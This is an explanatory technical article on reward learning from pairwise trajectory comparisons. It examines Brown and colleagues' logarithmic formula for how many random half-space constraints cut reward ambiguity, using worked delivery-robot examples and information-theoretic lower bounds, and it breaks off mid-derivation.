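# How many random half-space constraints are needed to narrow down a reward function

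## What is a half-space constraint on reward weights, and what counts as ambiguity?

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer, from what people do or prefer, which goal an artificial agent should pursue. The goal takes the form of a reward function, a rule that gives every situation a number. Programmers can write such a rule by hand for a board game, but Abbeel and Ng point out in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that for a task like driving, it may be hard to specify exactly how to trade off the different things a driver wants.

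One way to narrow down a reward function is to show a person two runs of the agent and ask which is better. Each answer rules out some of the candidate reward functions. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, concluded that very few answers remove most of the ambiguity about the reward, since log2(1/(1 − x/100)) random ones are enough to remove x percent of it. Judging that claim requires knowing what a single answer rules out and what quantity the percentage refers to.

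### Rewards, returns and feature counts

The usual model of an agent that acts step by step is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ (at least 0 and below 1) that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is the agent's rule of conduct: for each state, a probability for each action. One run of a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The return of a trajectory is its discounted total reward:

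J = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward that arrives two steps after the start counts for 0.81 of its face value.

Now suppose that n measurable features describe each state, and write φ(s) for the list of their values. A linear reward is a weighted sum of them, R(s) = w·φ(s), where the reward weights w are n numbers that fix how much each feature counts. The true weights, which the learner does not know, are w*. Putting the linear reward into the formula for the return and pulling w out of the sum gives

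J = w·(φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …) = w·Φ

The bracketed term, Φ, contains the trajectory's feature counts, which are the discounted totals of each feature over the trajectory. The return depends only on these n numbers and the weights, however long the trajectory is. A policy may produce many different trajectories, so for a policy the same equation holds with expected feature counts.

Assuming a linear reward is less restrictive than it might seem, because Brown and colleagues allow features of any complexity, such as the activations of a deep neural network. The assumption does require that the features are fixed in advance and that some weighted sum of them is the true reward. If the designers left out something people care about, narrowing down w will not add it to the reward.

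### From a comparison to a half-space

*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) describes a delivery robot whose rewards for mud and for each action are in the ratio −3 to −1. The example here uses only those two features, so w* = (−3, −1). It ignores discounting and gives the robot three made-up routes to the same door.

| Route | Mud patches crossed | Actions taken | True return |
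|---|---|---|---|
| Short detour | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| Straight through | 1 | 4 | −7 |
| Long detour | 0 | 9 | −9 |

A person now tells the learner, truthfully, that the short detour is better than going straight through. "Better" means a higher return, so w·Φ_short > w·Φ_straight. Moving everything to one side gives

w·(Φ_short − Φ_straight) > 0

The difference in feature counts is (0 − 1, 6 − 4) = (−1, 2), so the condition is −w_mud + 2w_action > 0, or w_mud < 2w_action. If w_action is negative, a mud patch reduces the reward by more than two actions do. Lee and colleagues derive essentially the same bound from a robot that takes two extra actions to avoid mud.

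To see the geometry, plot every possible pair of weights as a point on a sheet of paper, with w_mud across and w_action up. The equation w_mud = 2w_action is a straight line through the origin, and the comparison rules out every point on the line or on the wrong side of it. What survives is a half-plane. The difference (−1, 2) is an arrow at right angles to the line, pointing to the side that survives; its name is the normal. With three features the line becomes a plane, with n features a hyperplane of n − 1 dimensions, and the surviving side is a half-space. For any two trajectories, "A is better than B" becomes the half-space constraint

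w·(Φ_A − Φ_B) > 0

Its boundary always passes through the origin, because the expression contains no constant term: setting w to zero makes it zero, whatever the trajectories.

In a second comparison, going straight through is better than the long detour. The difference in feature counts is (1, −5), so w_mud > 5w_action. Both conditions can hold only if w_action is negative, and then the penalty for mud is between two and five times the penalty for an action. The true ratio, three, is within this range. The feasible set is all weight vectors that satisfy every constraint so far, which here form a wedge with its tip at the origin.

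So far, we have assumed that the person's answer is correct. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a common model of human error, in which the person is more likely to pick the better trajectory but sometimes picks the worse one. The chance that a person picks A over B is exp(βJ_A) / (exp(βJ_A) + exp(βJ_B)), where β measures how reliable the person is. The robot's two best routes differ by one point, so the person picks the better one 73 percent of the time if β = 1 and 99.3 percent of the time if β = 5. The answer gives an exact half-space constraint only in the limit of large β. In that limit, demonstrations, corrections and emergency stops also become half-space constraints.

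### Why behaviour alone leaves the reward open

Inverse reinforcement learning was a source of such constraints before comparisons were. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that earns as much of a given reward as possible, while inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They identified a key issue they called degeneracy, which is that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected return.

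The extreme member of that set is the reward that is zero everywhere. Every policy then has a return of zero, so any behavior is optimal. Nontrivial rewards can be ambiguous too. A robot that always takes the short detour is behaving optimally whether the penalty for mud is 3, 10 or 1,000. Mathematicians call this an ill-posed problem because the data do not determine a single answer.

All these rewards lead to the same route here, but the differences between them matter once the surroundings change. If the short detour is closed, going straight through (−7) beats the long detour (−9) under the true weights. Under the weights (−10, −1), going straight through scores −14, so the robot takes the long detour. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) makes the general point that rewards that explain an expert's behaviour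 equally well can lead to different behaviour in a new environment. The paper uses "feasible set" for the rewards consistent with the expert's behaviour.

For linear rewards, that set has the same geometry as a set of comparisons. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with the behavioural equivalence class of a policy, their term for all the weights under which the policy is optimal. Summarising a result of Ng and Russell, they describe it as an intersection of half-spaces. Take any state s, an action a that is optimal there, and any alternative action b. Let μ(s, a) be the expected feature counts if the agent takes a first and follows the policy afterwards, and define μ(s, b) likewise. The policy is optimal if

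w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

for every state and every alternative. Each inequality is a comparison in disguise, between keeping to the policy and departing from it once before returning to it. The construction remains in use: *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) relies on it to model what people infer about a robot's reward from its demonstrations.

How much a demonstration rules out depends on where the agent starts. Brown and Niekum use a grid of six white and grey cells, with one reward weight for each colour. The full optimal policy implies that both weights are negative and that grey is bad enough for an agent starting in the top right corner to go around it. A demonstration from a less informative starting cell leaves it possible that the two weights are equal. A single trajectory from the top right corner would constrain the weights as tightly as the full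 policy does.

These inequalities allow equality, so the all-zero reward satisfies every one of them. A strict comparison excludes it, because zero is not greater than zero, and Brown and colleagues count this among the advantages of ranked trajectories. This removes only a single point from a continuum, so the larger reduction in ambiguity has to come from the amount of space that comparisons cut away.

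### Volume as a measure of ambiguity

Brown and colleagues define reward ambiguity as the volume of the feasible set, counting only weight vectors w of length at most 1. Some limit on length is needed because if w satisfies a set of half-space constraints, so do 2w and 1,000w, since multiplying w by a positive number doesn't change the sign of its dot product with any vector. Without a limit, the robot's wedge would have infinite area, as would the whole plane before the first constraint, so a percentage reduction would be meaningless.

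The limit on length does not exclude any way of ranking trajectories. For example, dividing (−3, −1) by its length, √10, gives roughly (−0.95, −0.32), which ranks every pair of routes the same way as the original weights.

Inside the limit, volume is proportional to the chance that a weight vector picked at random from the starting set agrees with all the answers so far. We can therefore estimate it by scattering random points over the starting set and counting how many satisfy every constraint, a method Brown and Niekum attribute to Cakmak and Lopes (2012). For the robot, we can calculate it directly, because the starting set is a disc and the wedge between the two boundary lines is 15.3 degrees wide. The remaining fraction, which is the volume of the feasible set divided by its starting volume, is 15.3 out of 360, or 4.2 percent, so two comparisons have cut the ambiguity by 95.8 percent.

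"Length" can be defined in more than one way, though. Brown and colleagues leave the definition open in their main text but use the sum of absolute values in their proof, which turns the disc into a diamond. Larian and colleagues use Euclidean length. Cakmak and Lopes's method draws points from a cube (a square in two dimensions), with each weight between −1 and 1. The choice makes little difference for the robot's wedge, which fills 4.2 percent of the disc, 4.2 percent of the diamond and 3.8 percent of the square.

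Ambiguity is always measured as a percentage of some chosen starting shape, and with many features that choice can matter a great deal. The n-dimensional diamond extends √n times as far along an axis as along a diagonal, and the volume of a narrow cone grows with the nth power of its length. With ten features, a thin cone around an axis holds about 100,000 times the volume of an equally thin cone around a diagonal, while in a Euclidean ball the two volumes are equal. Lazzati and Metelli raise a related objection to the cube, which is that spreading probability evenly over it makes some policies more likely than others before any of the expert's behavior is observed.

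For all three shapes, the first constraint removes exactly half of the starting set, whatever the constraint's direction and however many features there are. This is because each shape is symmetric about the origin, so if it contains w, it also contains −w. For any hyperplane through the origin with normal v, swapping every w for −w maps the points where w·v is positive onto the points where w·v is negative. The swap preserves volume, so the two sides are equally large, and the hyperplane itself has no volume. Each halving of the remaining fraction is one bit of information.

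The argument does not extend to the second constraint, because half a disc is not symmetric about the origin. In the robot's case, the first comparison left 180 degrees and the second left 15.3, so the second removed more than nine tenths of the remaining angle. A second line close to the first would have removed almost nothing.

### What a full ranking adds to the best policy

Behaviour and comparisons both yield half-spaces, so one can ask which leaves less ambiguity. Brown and colleagues compare the two extremes, a learner who knows the optimal policy and one who knows the complete ranking of all policies. Their Proposition 2 is that the ranking never leaves more ambiguity than the optimal policy.

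Knowing that π* is optimal gives one constraint, w·(Φ_π* − Φ_π) ≥ 0, for every other policy π. Knowing the ranking gives one such constraint for every pair of policies, with the better one first. Since π* is at the top of the ranking, the ranking's constraints include all the constraints from knowing that π* is optimal. Any weights that satisfy the ranking's constraints therefore also make π* optimal, so the feasible set for the ranking lies inside the feasible set for the optimal policy and cannot have a larger volume.

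The robot's three routes show where the gain comes from. Suppose the learner knows only that the short detour is best. The short detour beats going straight through, so w_mud < 2w_action, and it beats the long detour, so w_action is negative. The penalty for mud is then more than twice the penalty for an action, with no upper limit, and the wedge covers 7.4 percent of the disc. The full ranking also compares the two routes the robot would never have taken, and puts going straight through above the long detour. This caps the mud penalty at five times the action penalty and reduces the wedge to 4.2 percent of the disc. It also rules out the weights (−10, −1), which sent the robot the wrong way when the short detour closed.

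Proposition 2 allows a tie, in which the ranking adds nothing. Larian and colleagues prove a strict version, in which unlimited comparisons leave less volume than unlimited optimal demonstrations. They assume that at least one true comparison rules out a region of positive volume that the demonstrations do not. This is a mild condition on environments, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion.

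Neither result addresses how quickly the feasible set shrinks, and with few queries the order can reverse. In a grid world with two features, Larian and colleagues allowed five queries for each kind of feedback, and demonstrations left the smallest feasible set. A demonstration yields many constraints because it contrasts the chosen action with the alternatives at every state along the way, whereas a comparison yields exactly one. Comparisons took 15 to 20 queries to reach a similarly small set. A learner with a limited supply of comparisons therefore needs to know how many half-space constraints it takes to reduce the volume of the feasible set by x percent.

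## Where does the logarithmic formula come from?

Brown and colleagues give their answer in Corollary 1 of the 2019 paper. To reduce the ambiguity by x percent, it suffices to have

k = log₂(1/(1 − x/100))

random half-space constraints. A logarithm to base 2 counts halvings: log₂ 8 is 3 because halving 8 three times gives 1. For a reduction of 75 percent, the expression in the outer brackets is 1/0.25 = 4, and log₂ 4 = 2, so two constraints are enough. The idea behind the formula is that each random constraint removes half of whatever is still there to remove.

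### The job the formula does in its paper

The paper's subject is imitation learning, in which an agent learns a task from demonstrations. An imitator usually performs no better than its demonstrator, and the paper asks when it can. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Ranking-Based Reward Extrapolation without Rankings*, a version of the same paper under another title, prove that the imitator is certain to do better if

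best possible return − demonstrator's average return > ε_Φ + 2ε/(1 − γ)

The left side is how far the demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible return. On the right, ε is the largest error in the learned reward at any state, and ε_Φ is the largest difference in any expected feature count between the imitator's policy and the best policy. With γ = 0.9, ε is multiplied by 20. If the demonstrator falls one point short and the feature counts agree to within 0.3, the guarantee holds as long as the learned reward is off by less than 0.035 in every state.

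Given an accurate reward, a good optimisation algorithm can keep ε_Φ small, so Brown and colleagues focus on the reward error and argue that rankings reduce it. In their example, an expert chooses one of three exits at a fork. This choice doesn't show which of the other two is worse, but a full ranking does. Proposition 2 extends the point to any set of policies, and Corollary 1 describes how quickly random comparisons reduce the ambiguity.

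Brown and colleagues use this to explain why rankings can help a learner surpass its demonstrator. The link to the guarantee is informal, though, because the guarantee depends on the largest error in the reward while the corollary is about volume, and they do not derive a bound on one from the other.

### What a random constraint can remove

In the proof, which is in an appendix, R and J are sets of weight vectors, not the reward and the return as they were above. The right-hand column below applies the definitions to the delivery robot and its three routes.

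| Set | What it contains | Robot example |
|---|---|---|
| H | Every weight vector whose absolute values add up to at most 1 | The whole diamond |
| X | The half-spaces from all true comparisons between trajectories | 3 half-spaces |
| R | The members of H that satisfy every constraint in X | 4.2 percent of H |
| J | The rest of H | 95.8 percent of H |

The weights in R satisfy every true comparison, so no true comparison can remove them. Every member of J fails at least one, so a learner who went through all of X would eliminate J and keep R. The proof is about how fast J shrinks.

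In this proof, a random constraint is drawn uniformly from X, so each true comparison is equally likely to be chosen. This differs from an isotropic random constraint, whose normal is equally likely to point in any direction. The directions of the normals in X depend on the environment's trajectories, so there may be many normals in some directions and none in others.

### Counting eliminations

To simplify the counting, Brown and colleagues assume that J contains a finite number of weight vectors. They use the same letter for a set and its size. Treating J as finite loses little generality, because a grid of points can fill the diamond. As the grid gets finer, the share of points in any region approaches that region's share of the volume.

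Each half-space in X eliminates the members of J whose dot product with its normal is zero or negative. T is the total number of eliminations across all the half-spaces in X, counting repeats, so a weight vector eliminated by five half-spaces adds five to T.

Suppose, for example, that J has 1,000 members and X has 100 half-spaces, each of which eliminates 500 members of J, so T is 50,000. A half-space drawn at random eliminates T/X members of J on average, here 500, because T/X is the average length of a list. For the first draw, this needs no further assumption.

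The next draw is harder, because some of the weight vectors on the next list have already gone. To keep track of them, the proof needs to know how much T has fallen. A weight vector that leaves J disappears from every list it was on, and the average member of J is on T/J lists, or 50 in the example. Brown and colleagues assume that eliminations fall evenly on the hypotheses, so the vectors just removed were also on T/J lists each. The draw then reduces T by

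(T/X) × (T/J) = T²/(JX)

which is 500 × 50 = 25,000 in the example. This is a real restriction (some of the robot's false weights fail all three comparisons and others fail only one), and an uneven spread would make the formula too optimistic, since a weight vector on many lists is more likely to go early.

### From one draw to repeated halving

Write J_k and T_k for the two counts after k constraints. Applying the same reasoning after every draw gives a pair of recurrences, equations that produce each value from the one before:

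J_{k+1} = J_k − T_k/(X − k)

T_{k+1} = T_k − T_k²/(J_k(X − k))

The divisor is X − k because the learner never draws the same half-space twice. Brown and colleagues then make two approximations, one about the size of X and one about the size of R.

If X is large, X − k is close to X. In the example, the 99 unused lists hold 25,000 entries after the first draw, or about 252.5 each, and the approximation gives 250. Realistic environments have far more comparisons. An agent that chooses among four actions for ten steps has just over a million possible action sequences, and so about 550 billion pairs. But with the robot's three pairs, the approximation is already poor at the second draw.

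If R is small compared with H, then J is nearly the whole of H. Each half-space eliminates half of H, so it also eliminates about half of J. Every list then starts with J₀/2 entries, and T₀ = J₀X/2. The recurrences become

J_{k+1} = J_k − T_k/X

T_{k+1} = T_k − T_k²/(J_kX)

and their solution is

J_k = J₀/2^k and T_k = J₀X/2^(k+1)

Brown and colleagues check the solution by substitution. In the equation for J, for instance, the right side becomes J₀/2^k − J₀/2^(k+1), which equals the left side, J₀/2^(k+1). In the example, J goes from 1,000 to 500, 250, 125 and so on.

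A shorter derivation shows that the logarithmic formula depends on the even-spread assumption. Let p be T_k/(J_kX), the share of all half-spaces that would eliminate an average surviving member of J. The simplified recurrences multiply both J and T by 1 − p at every draw, so p never changes. It starts at one half because the diamond is symmetric and R is small, so every draw removes half of what remains of J. It stays at one half because, under the even-spread assumption, the false weights that have survived twenty constraints are as easy to eliminate as the ones the learner began with.

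Theorem 2 turns the solution around. To bring J down to a size ε (here a target size, unrelated to the reward error), it suffices to have

k = log₂(J₀/ε)

random constraints. Corollary 1 expresses the target as a percentage. After k constraints, the share of J that has gone is (J₀ − J₀/2^k)/J₀ = 1 − 1/2^k. Setting this equal to x/100 gives 2^k = 1/(1 − x/100), and taking logarithms gives the formula.

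Brown and colleagues set out to find a lower bound on the expected number of hypotheses that k constraints remove, and each step of the recurrences uses the average from the previous draw. "Suffices" therefore means "suffices on average." After seven constraints, the formula puts the average remaining share of J at 0.8 percent, but an unlucky set of seven may leave much more.

If the average is right, Markov's inequality can be used to bound the chance that too much of J is left. Under this inequality, a quantity that is never negative has a probability of at most 1/c of reaching c times its average. After 11 constraints, the average share of J left is 1/2,048. Since 1 percent is just over 20 times that, the chance that 1 percent or more is left is below 5 percent. Eleven constraints would therefore be enough for a learner to be 95 percent sure of removing 99 percent of J, whereas Corollary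 1 gives 7.

### What the formula gives

Since a learner cannot ask for a third of a comparison, the results have to go up to the next whole number.

| Reduction wanted | 1/(1 − x/100) | Formula | Constraints, rounded up | Average share left after that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 75% | 4 | 2 | 2 | 25% |
| 90% | 10 | 3.32 | 4 | 6.25% |
| 95% | 20 | 4.32 | 5 | 3.13% |
| 99% | 100 | 6.64 | 7 | 0.78% |
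| 99.9% | 1,000 | 9.97 | 10 | 0.10% |

Reducing what remains by a factor of ten takes another 3.32 constraints, whether from 100 percent to 10 percent or from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. No finite number of constraints achieves a 100 percent reduction.

The number of reward weights, n, does not appear in the formula. Ten random comparisons would remove 99.9 percent of J both for a robot with two features and for a neural network with 2,000. This is surprising if one thinks of comparisons as similar to linear equations, since it takes n independent equations to fix n unknowns. The proof does not depend on n because the only geometric fact that Brown and colleagues use is that a hyperplane through the origin cuts H in half, which is true in any number of dimensions, and the rest of the proof is counting. Without the even-spread assumption, n could have mattered, because the way eliminations fall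 on the hypotheses depends on how the half-spaces overlap, which is a matter of geometry.

### The removable part and the whole feasible set

In the appendix, Corollary 1 is about reducing J by x percent. The main text describes the same result as a reduction in "reward function ambiguity", which covers the entire feasible set. After k constraints, that set consists of R and what is left of J, so the two descriptions agree only if R is negligible. The argument uses the assumption that R is small both to conclude that the first cut removes half of J and to treat a statement about J as one about ambiguity.

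Suppose every route to the robot's door crosses exactly one mud patch. Any two routes then have the same amount of mud, so every comparison gives the same constraint, that actions lower the reward. R is half of the diamond. A single comparison removes all of J, a 100 percent reduction by the proof's measure, but the ambiguity falls by only 50 percent and will never fall further.

Even a small R matters when the goal is to remove most of the ambiguity. If R is 4 percent of H and the other assumptions stay the same, each constraint removes slightly more than half of J (50/96, or 52 percent), so J shrinks a little faster than the formula predicts. The feasible set as a whole shrinks more slowly, because no question the learner asks can remove R, which is 4 percent of the starting volume. Cutting the ambiguity by 95 percent takes seven constraints on average instead of five, and cutting it by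 99 percent is impossible.

The size of R depends on the environment. Larian and colleagues prove a general result about two environments with the same features and true weights. If the second environment's trajectories produce a difference in feature counts that can't be built by scaling and adding differences from the first, then some wrong weight vector satisfies every constraint available in the first environment but fails one in the second, so more comparisons in the first would never rule it out. In the example with mud on every route, a second building with a dry corridor would settle whether mud is bad.

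The theorem shows that some ambiguity remains without giving its volume, so it does not by itself refute the assumption that R is small. But Larian and colleagues also show that the amount can differ between similar-looking environments. In two small grids with the same white and grey features and the same true reward, one layout leaves a strictly larger feasible set than the other, even with unlimited feedback. A test on 200 random layouts confirmed that the remaining ambiguity depends on the layout. To apply Corollary 1 to ambiguity as a whole, one would first need to estimate R for the specific environment.

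### Later versions of the result

Brown's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), appeared a year after the paper and repeats the result with the same proof and approximations. Theorem 2 and Corollary 1 become Theorem 3 and Corollary 2. The changes are editorial. The thesis uses X throughout for the total number of half-spaces, which one sentence of the earlier proof called K. It keeps an error in the definition of X, where the printed condition requires a trajectory's return to be greater than itself instead of greater than the other trajectory's. It also keeps the difference in wording between the main chapter, which uses "reward function ambiguity", and the appendix, which uses J.

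The propositions of Larian and colleagues, whose paper Brown co-wrote six years later, neither depend on the logarithmic rate nor correct it.

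## What is the smallest number of constraints that could ever be enough?

If the formula of Brown and colleagues is right, each random constraint halves the remaining set of reward functions, on average. Choosing comparisons more cleverly cannot beat that, because a yes/no answer can at most halve the set on average. A second limit, which depends on the number of features, applies when the learner fixes all its questions in advance, as it does when it draws them at random.

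### How much one answer can tell

Suppose a learner asks whether trajectory A is better than trajectory B. Let p be the share of the current feasible set on which the answer is yes. If every weight vector in the set is equally likely to be the true one, p is also the probability of a yes. A yes shrinks the set to p of its size and a no shrinks it to 1 − p. Since one bit is one halving, a yes is worth log₂(1/p) bits and a no is worth log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, is the entropy of the answer:

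H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

The entropy is exactly 1 bit when p is 0.5, 0.47 bits when p is 0.9, 0.08 bits when p is 0.99, and zero when the learner already knows the answer. It never exceeds 1 bit, because an answer that would remove most of the set is unlikely. Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994) derive this expression for any learner that receives yes/no labels in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning*, and note the one-bit ceiling. The ceiling assumes error-free answers, and an answer that may be wrong carries less information.

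A particular answer can still provide much more than one bit. The delivery robot's second comparison provided 3.56 bits by cutting 180 degrees to 15.3. But that answer had only an 8.5 percent chance, and the opposite answer would have provided 0.13 bits, so the question provided 0.42 bits on average.

### Why k answers leave at least 1/2^k

Each answer can come out in two ways, so k answers can come out in at most 2^k ways. Each combination of answers corresponds to one part of the starting set, the part whose weight vectors would produce those answers. Call the number of parts m and their shares of the starting volume p₁ to p_m. A true weight vector w* drawn uniformly from the starting set lands in part i with probability p_i, and the remaining fraction is then p_i. Therefore

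average remaining fraction = p₁² + p₂² + … + p_m² ≥ 1/m ≥ 1/2^k

The first inequality holds because the squares of m numbers that add up to 1 have the smallest sum when the numbers are equal.

This argument holds however the learner picks its questions, even if it chooses each one based on all the earlier answers. Any method therefore needs at least the number of answers given in Corollary 1 to bring the average remaining fraction down to 1 − x/100. Brown and colleagues present this number of random constraints as sufficient, and it is also the minimum for any method.

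The 25 percent floor for two answers applies to the average over possible true weights, so a single case can fall below it. The boundary lines of the robot's two comparisons cut the disc into two wedges of 15.3 degrees and two of 164.7 degrees. The robot's true weights happened to lie in a narrow wedge, which is 4.2 percent of the disc. Most possible true weights lie in the wide wedges, so the average remaining fraction is 42 percent.

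The number of parts also limits how often a learner can be this lucky. Three comparisons divide the starting volume into at most eight parts, so the parts that each hold 1 percent or less of it cover at most 8 percent in total. Three comparisons can therefore achieve a 99 percent reduction for at most 8 percent of possible true weights, and six comparisons for at most 64 percent. Guaranteeing this reduction for all possible true weights takes at least seven comparisons.

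The minimum can be reached in principle, because some hyperplane through the origin always divides the feasible set into two parts of equal volume. Rotating any hyperplane through the origin by half a turn swaps its two sides, so at some point in the rotation each side must contain half the set's volume. A learner that could always find two trajectories whose feature counts differ by a vector perpendicular to such a hyperplane would gain a full bit from every answer.

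### The history of the halving argument

The same arithmetic applies to the game of twenty questions. If every question cuts the remaining candidates in half, twenty answers are enough to identify one object among 2^20, or 1,048,576.

In machine learning, the set of hypotheses that agree with all the data so far is called the "version space", a name from Tom Mitchell's 1982 work. The feasible set is the version space of a learner whose hypotheses are reward weights. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, turned the idea into the halving algorithm, and traced it to Mitchell, to Angluin (1987) and to Barzdin and Freivald (1972). The algorithm keeps a list of all consistent hypotheses and predicts each answer by majority vote. Whenever the prediction is wrong, at least half of the hypotheses on the list were wrong too, and the algorithm removes them. Starting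 from N hypotheses, it can make at most log₂ N mistakes.

This theorem limits the number of mistakes but not the number of questions. An answer that the majority predicted correctly may remove almost no hypotheses. Littlestone gives a class of hypotheses in which each one is true of a single item and false of all the others. With 1,024 such hypotheses, the majority always predicts "false" and makes at most one mistake, but the learner might go through a thousand items before that mistake, removing one hypothesis each time. The proof of Corollary 1 needs every answer to halve the list, but Littlestone's argument guarantees this only when the answer goes against the majority.

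In generalised binary search, the learner chooses each question to split the remaining hypotheses as evenly as possible. Singling out one of N hypotheses still takes at least log₂ N answers, and *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) gives geometric conditions under which the search needs only a constant multiple of that. The conditions matter because an even split may not exist for a finite collection of half-spaces. *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* (Dasgupta, 2004) shows that the benefit of choosing questions depends heavily on the hypotheses and the questions available. In the best case the number of answers needed grows with the logarithm of the number of available questions, but in the worst case the learner has to ask them all.

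### Questions fixed in advance

The floor of 1/2^k allows for every combination of k answers, but many combinations are impossible. The robot's three routes can be compared in three pairs, which gives eight combinations of answers. Two of these are circular, so no reward can produce them. In one, the short detour beats going straight through, going straight through beats the long detour, and the long detour beats the short detour. The other reverses all three answers. That leaves six combinations, one for each ranking of the routes.

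For questions fixed in advance, the number of possible combinations is the number of cells into which k hyperplanes through the origin divide the space of weights. Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, credit the answer to Steiner, who proved it for two and three dimensions in 1826, and to Schläfli, who extended it to any number. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, applied it to pattern recognition, and machine learning researchers know it as Cover's theorem. With n features, the number of cells is

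N(k, n) = 2 × Σ_{i=0}^{n−1} C(k − 1, i)

where C(k − 1, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from k − 1. The formula holds when the hyperplanes are in general position, which means that any n of their normals are linearly independent (for k below n, that all of them are). Any other arrangement gives at most as many cells.

The count follows from adding one hyperplane at a time. A new hyperplane is itself a space of n − 1 dimensions, and the k existing ones cut it into N(k, n − 1) pieces. Each piece divides one old cell in two, so

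N(k + 1, n) = N(k, n) + N(k, n − 1)

With two features, a new line through the origin crosses exactly two of the existing wedges, however many there are, so k lines produce only 2k wedges even though k answers have 2^k combinations. If the true weights lie in a wedge that the new line doesn't cross, the learner already knows the answer to the new question and gains zero bits.

As long as k is no larger than n, the hyperplanes produce all 2^k cells. At k = 2n, exactly half of the combinations are possible, which lowers the limit from k bits to k − 1. Cover calls 2n the natural separating capacity of a surface with n degrees of freedom. Beyond that, the limit quickly falls further below k bits, because N(k, n) grows only like k to the power n − 1. With ten features, 20 fixed questions can yield at most 19 bits on average. A hundred can yield at most 41.8 bits, since N(100, 10) is about 3.8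 trillion, and doubling the number of questions to 200 raises the limit by only about nine bits.

For questions fixed in advance, the argument about squares now gives a higher floor of 1/N(k, n) on the average remaining fraction. The table shows the minimum number of comparisons this implies for different numbers of features.

| Reduction wanted | Logarithmic formula, rounded up | At least, with 2 features | With 3 features | With 5 features | With 10 features |
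|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 99% | 7 | 50 | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 500 | 33 | 12 | 10 |
| 99.9999% | 20 | 500,000 | 1,001 | 61 | 22 |

With two features, seven lines make 14 wedges, so seven random comparisons leave at least 7.1 percent of the disc on average. Corollary 1 predicts 0.78 percent, so its formula cannot be right in this case. More generally, 1/N(k, n) is larger than 1/2^k when k exceeds n. Beyond n constraints, the formula therefore predicts a smaller average remaining fraction than is geometrically possible, and the even-spread assumption behind it cannot hold for all true weights. For a neural network with 2,000 features, this limit does not rule the formula out until there are more than 2,000 constraints, but it also does not show that fewer random constraints achieve the predicted fraction.

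Even these minimums are optimistic, because they are calculated as if all the cells were the same size. Cover and Efron prove that a cell picked uniformly at random has an average share of 1/N(k, n). The true weight vector is more likely to lie in a large cell than in a small one, so the average remaining fraction is higher than the average cell's share. For example, the robot's four wedges average 25 percent of the disc, but the average remaining fraction is 42 percent.

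Comparisons that share trajectories give slightly less information. Cover also counted how many rankings of a set of points a linear function can produce. Each new trajectory adds one hyperplane for every trajectory already in the set, and each hyperplane adds as many cells as there are rankings of the existing trajectories with one fewer feature. Ten trajectories give 45 comparisons. With three features, 45 planes in general position would create 1,982 cells, but the ten trajectories allow only 1,742 rankings. The complete ranking therefore gives at most 10.8 bits on average, or about a quarter of a bit per comparison.

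This limit doesn't apply to a learner that chooses each question after seeing the last answer, but the floor of 1/2^k still does. The learner can choose each new hyperplane to cut the cell that fits the answers so far, and it doesn't matter how many other cells the hyperplane misses.

### The declining value of random answers

Cover's count limits the total information from k answers but doesn't show how that information is divided among them. Haussler and colleagues work this out for a learner that receives random examples. They assume the true hypothesis comes from a known probability distribution, and they measure the information in each answer by how much it shrinks the version space. The information from successive answers adds up, and the expected total can't exceed the logarithm of the number of cells, whatever the distribution. For half-spaces through the origin, this bound grows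 roughly like n log₂(k/n) once k is much larger than n.

They also prove that if the examples are independent draws from one distribution, the expected information from each answer is no greater than from the one before. Two examples together can't provide more information than the sum of what each would provide alone. Since they are equally likely to arrive in either order, the second adds, on average, no more than the first. The same argument applies to every consecutive pair in the sequence.

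For a reward with ten features, the hundredth random comparison gives no more information than the average of the first hundred, and that average is at most 0.418 bits. Under Corollary 1, the hundredth comparison would still give a full bit.

The better a learner can predict an answer, the less information it gains from it. Haussler and colleagues show that if a learner predicts the next answer using a hypothesis picked at random from the version space, its chance of being wrong is at most half the expected information in that answer, in bits. Over a hundred comparisons with ten features, such a learner would make at most 21 wrong predictions on average.

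## Does each random constraint halve what is left?

The first random constraint removes exactly half of the starting set. Brown and colleagues assume that every later constraint halves what remains. An exact calculation can test this for isotropic random constraints, for which the two approximations in the proof hold exactly. There are infinitely many such constraints, so X is as large as it can be, and together they rule out every direction except that of w*, so R has no volume. Any disagreement with the formula must therefore come from the even-spread assumption.

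### The chance that one constraint eliminates a weight vector

Take a false weight vector w at an angle θ to the true weights w*. Every constraint keeps w*, because the true reward sets its sign, so a constraint eliminates w exactly when its boundary passes between w and w*. To find the chance of this, look only at the plane that contains both vectors. The boundary cuts this plane in a line through the origin, and if the constraint is isotropic, the line is equally likely to point in any direction within a half-turn. It separates the two vectors if it falls within the angle θ between them. With θ in radians, so that a half-turn is π,

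chance that one constraint eliminates w = θ/π

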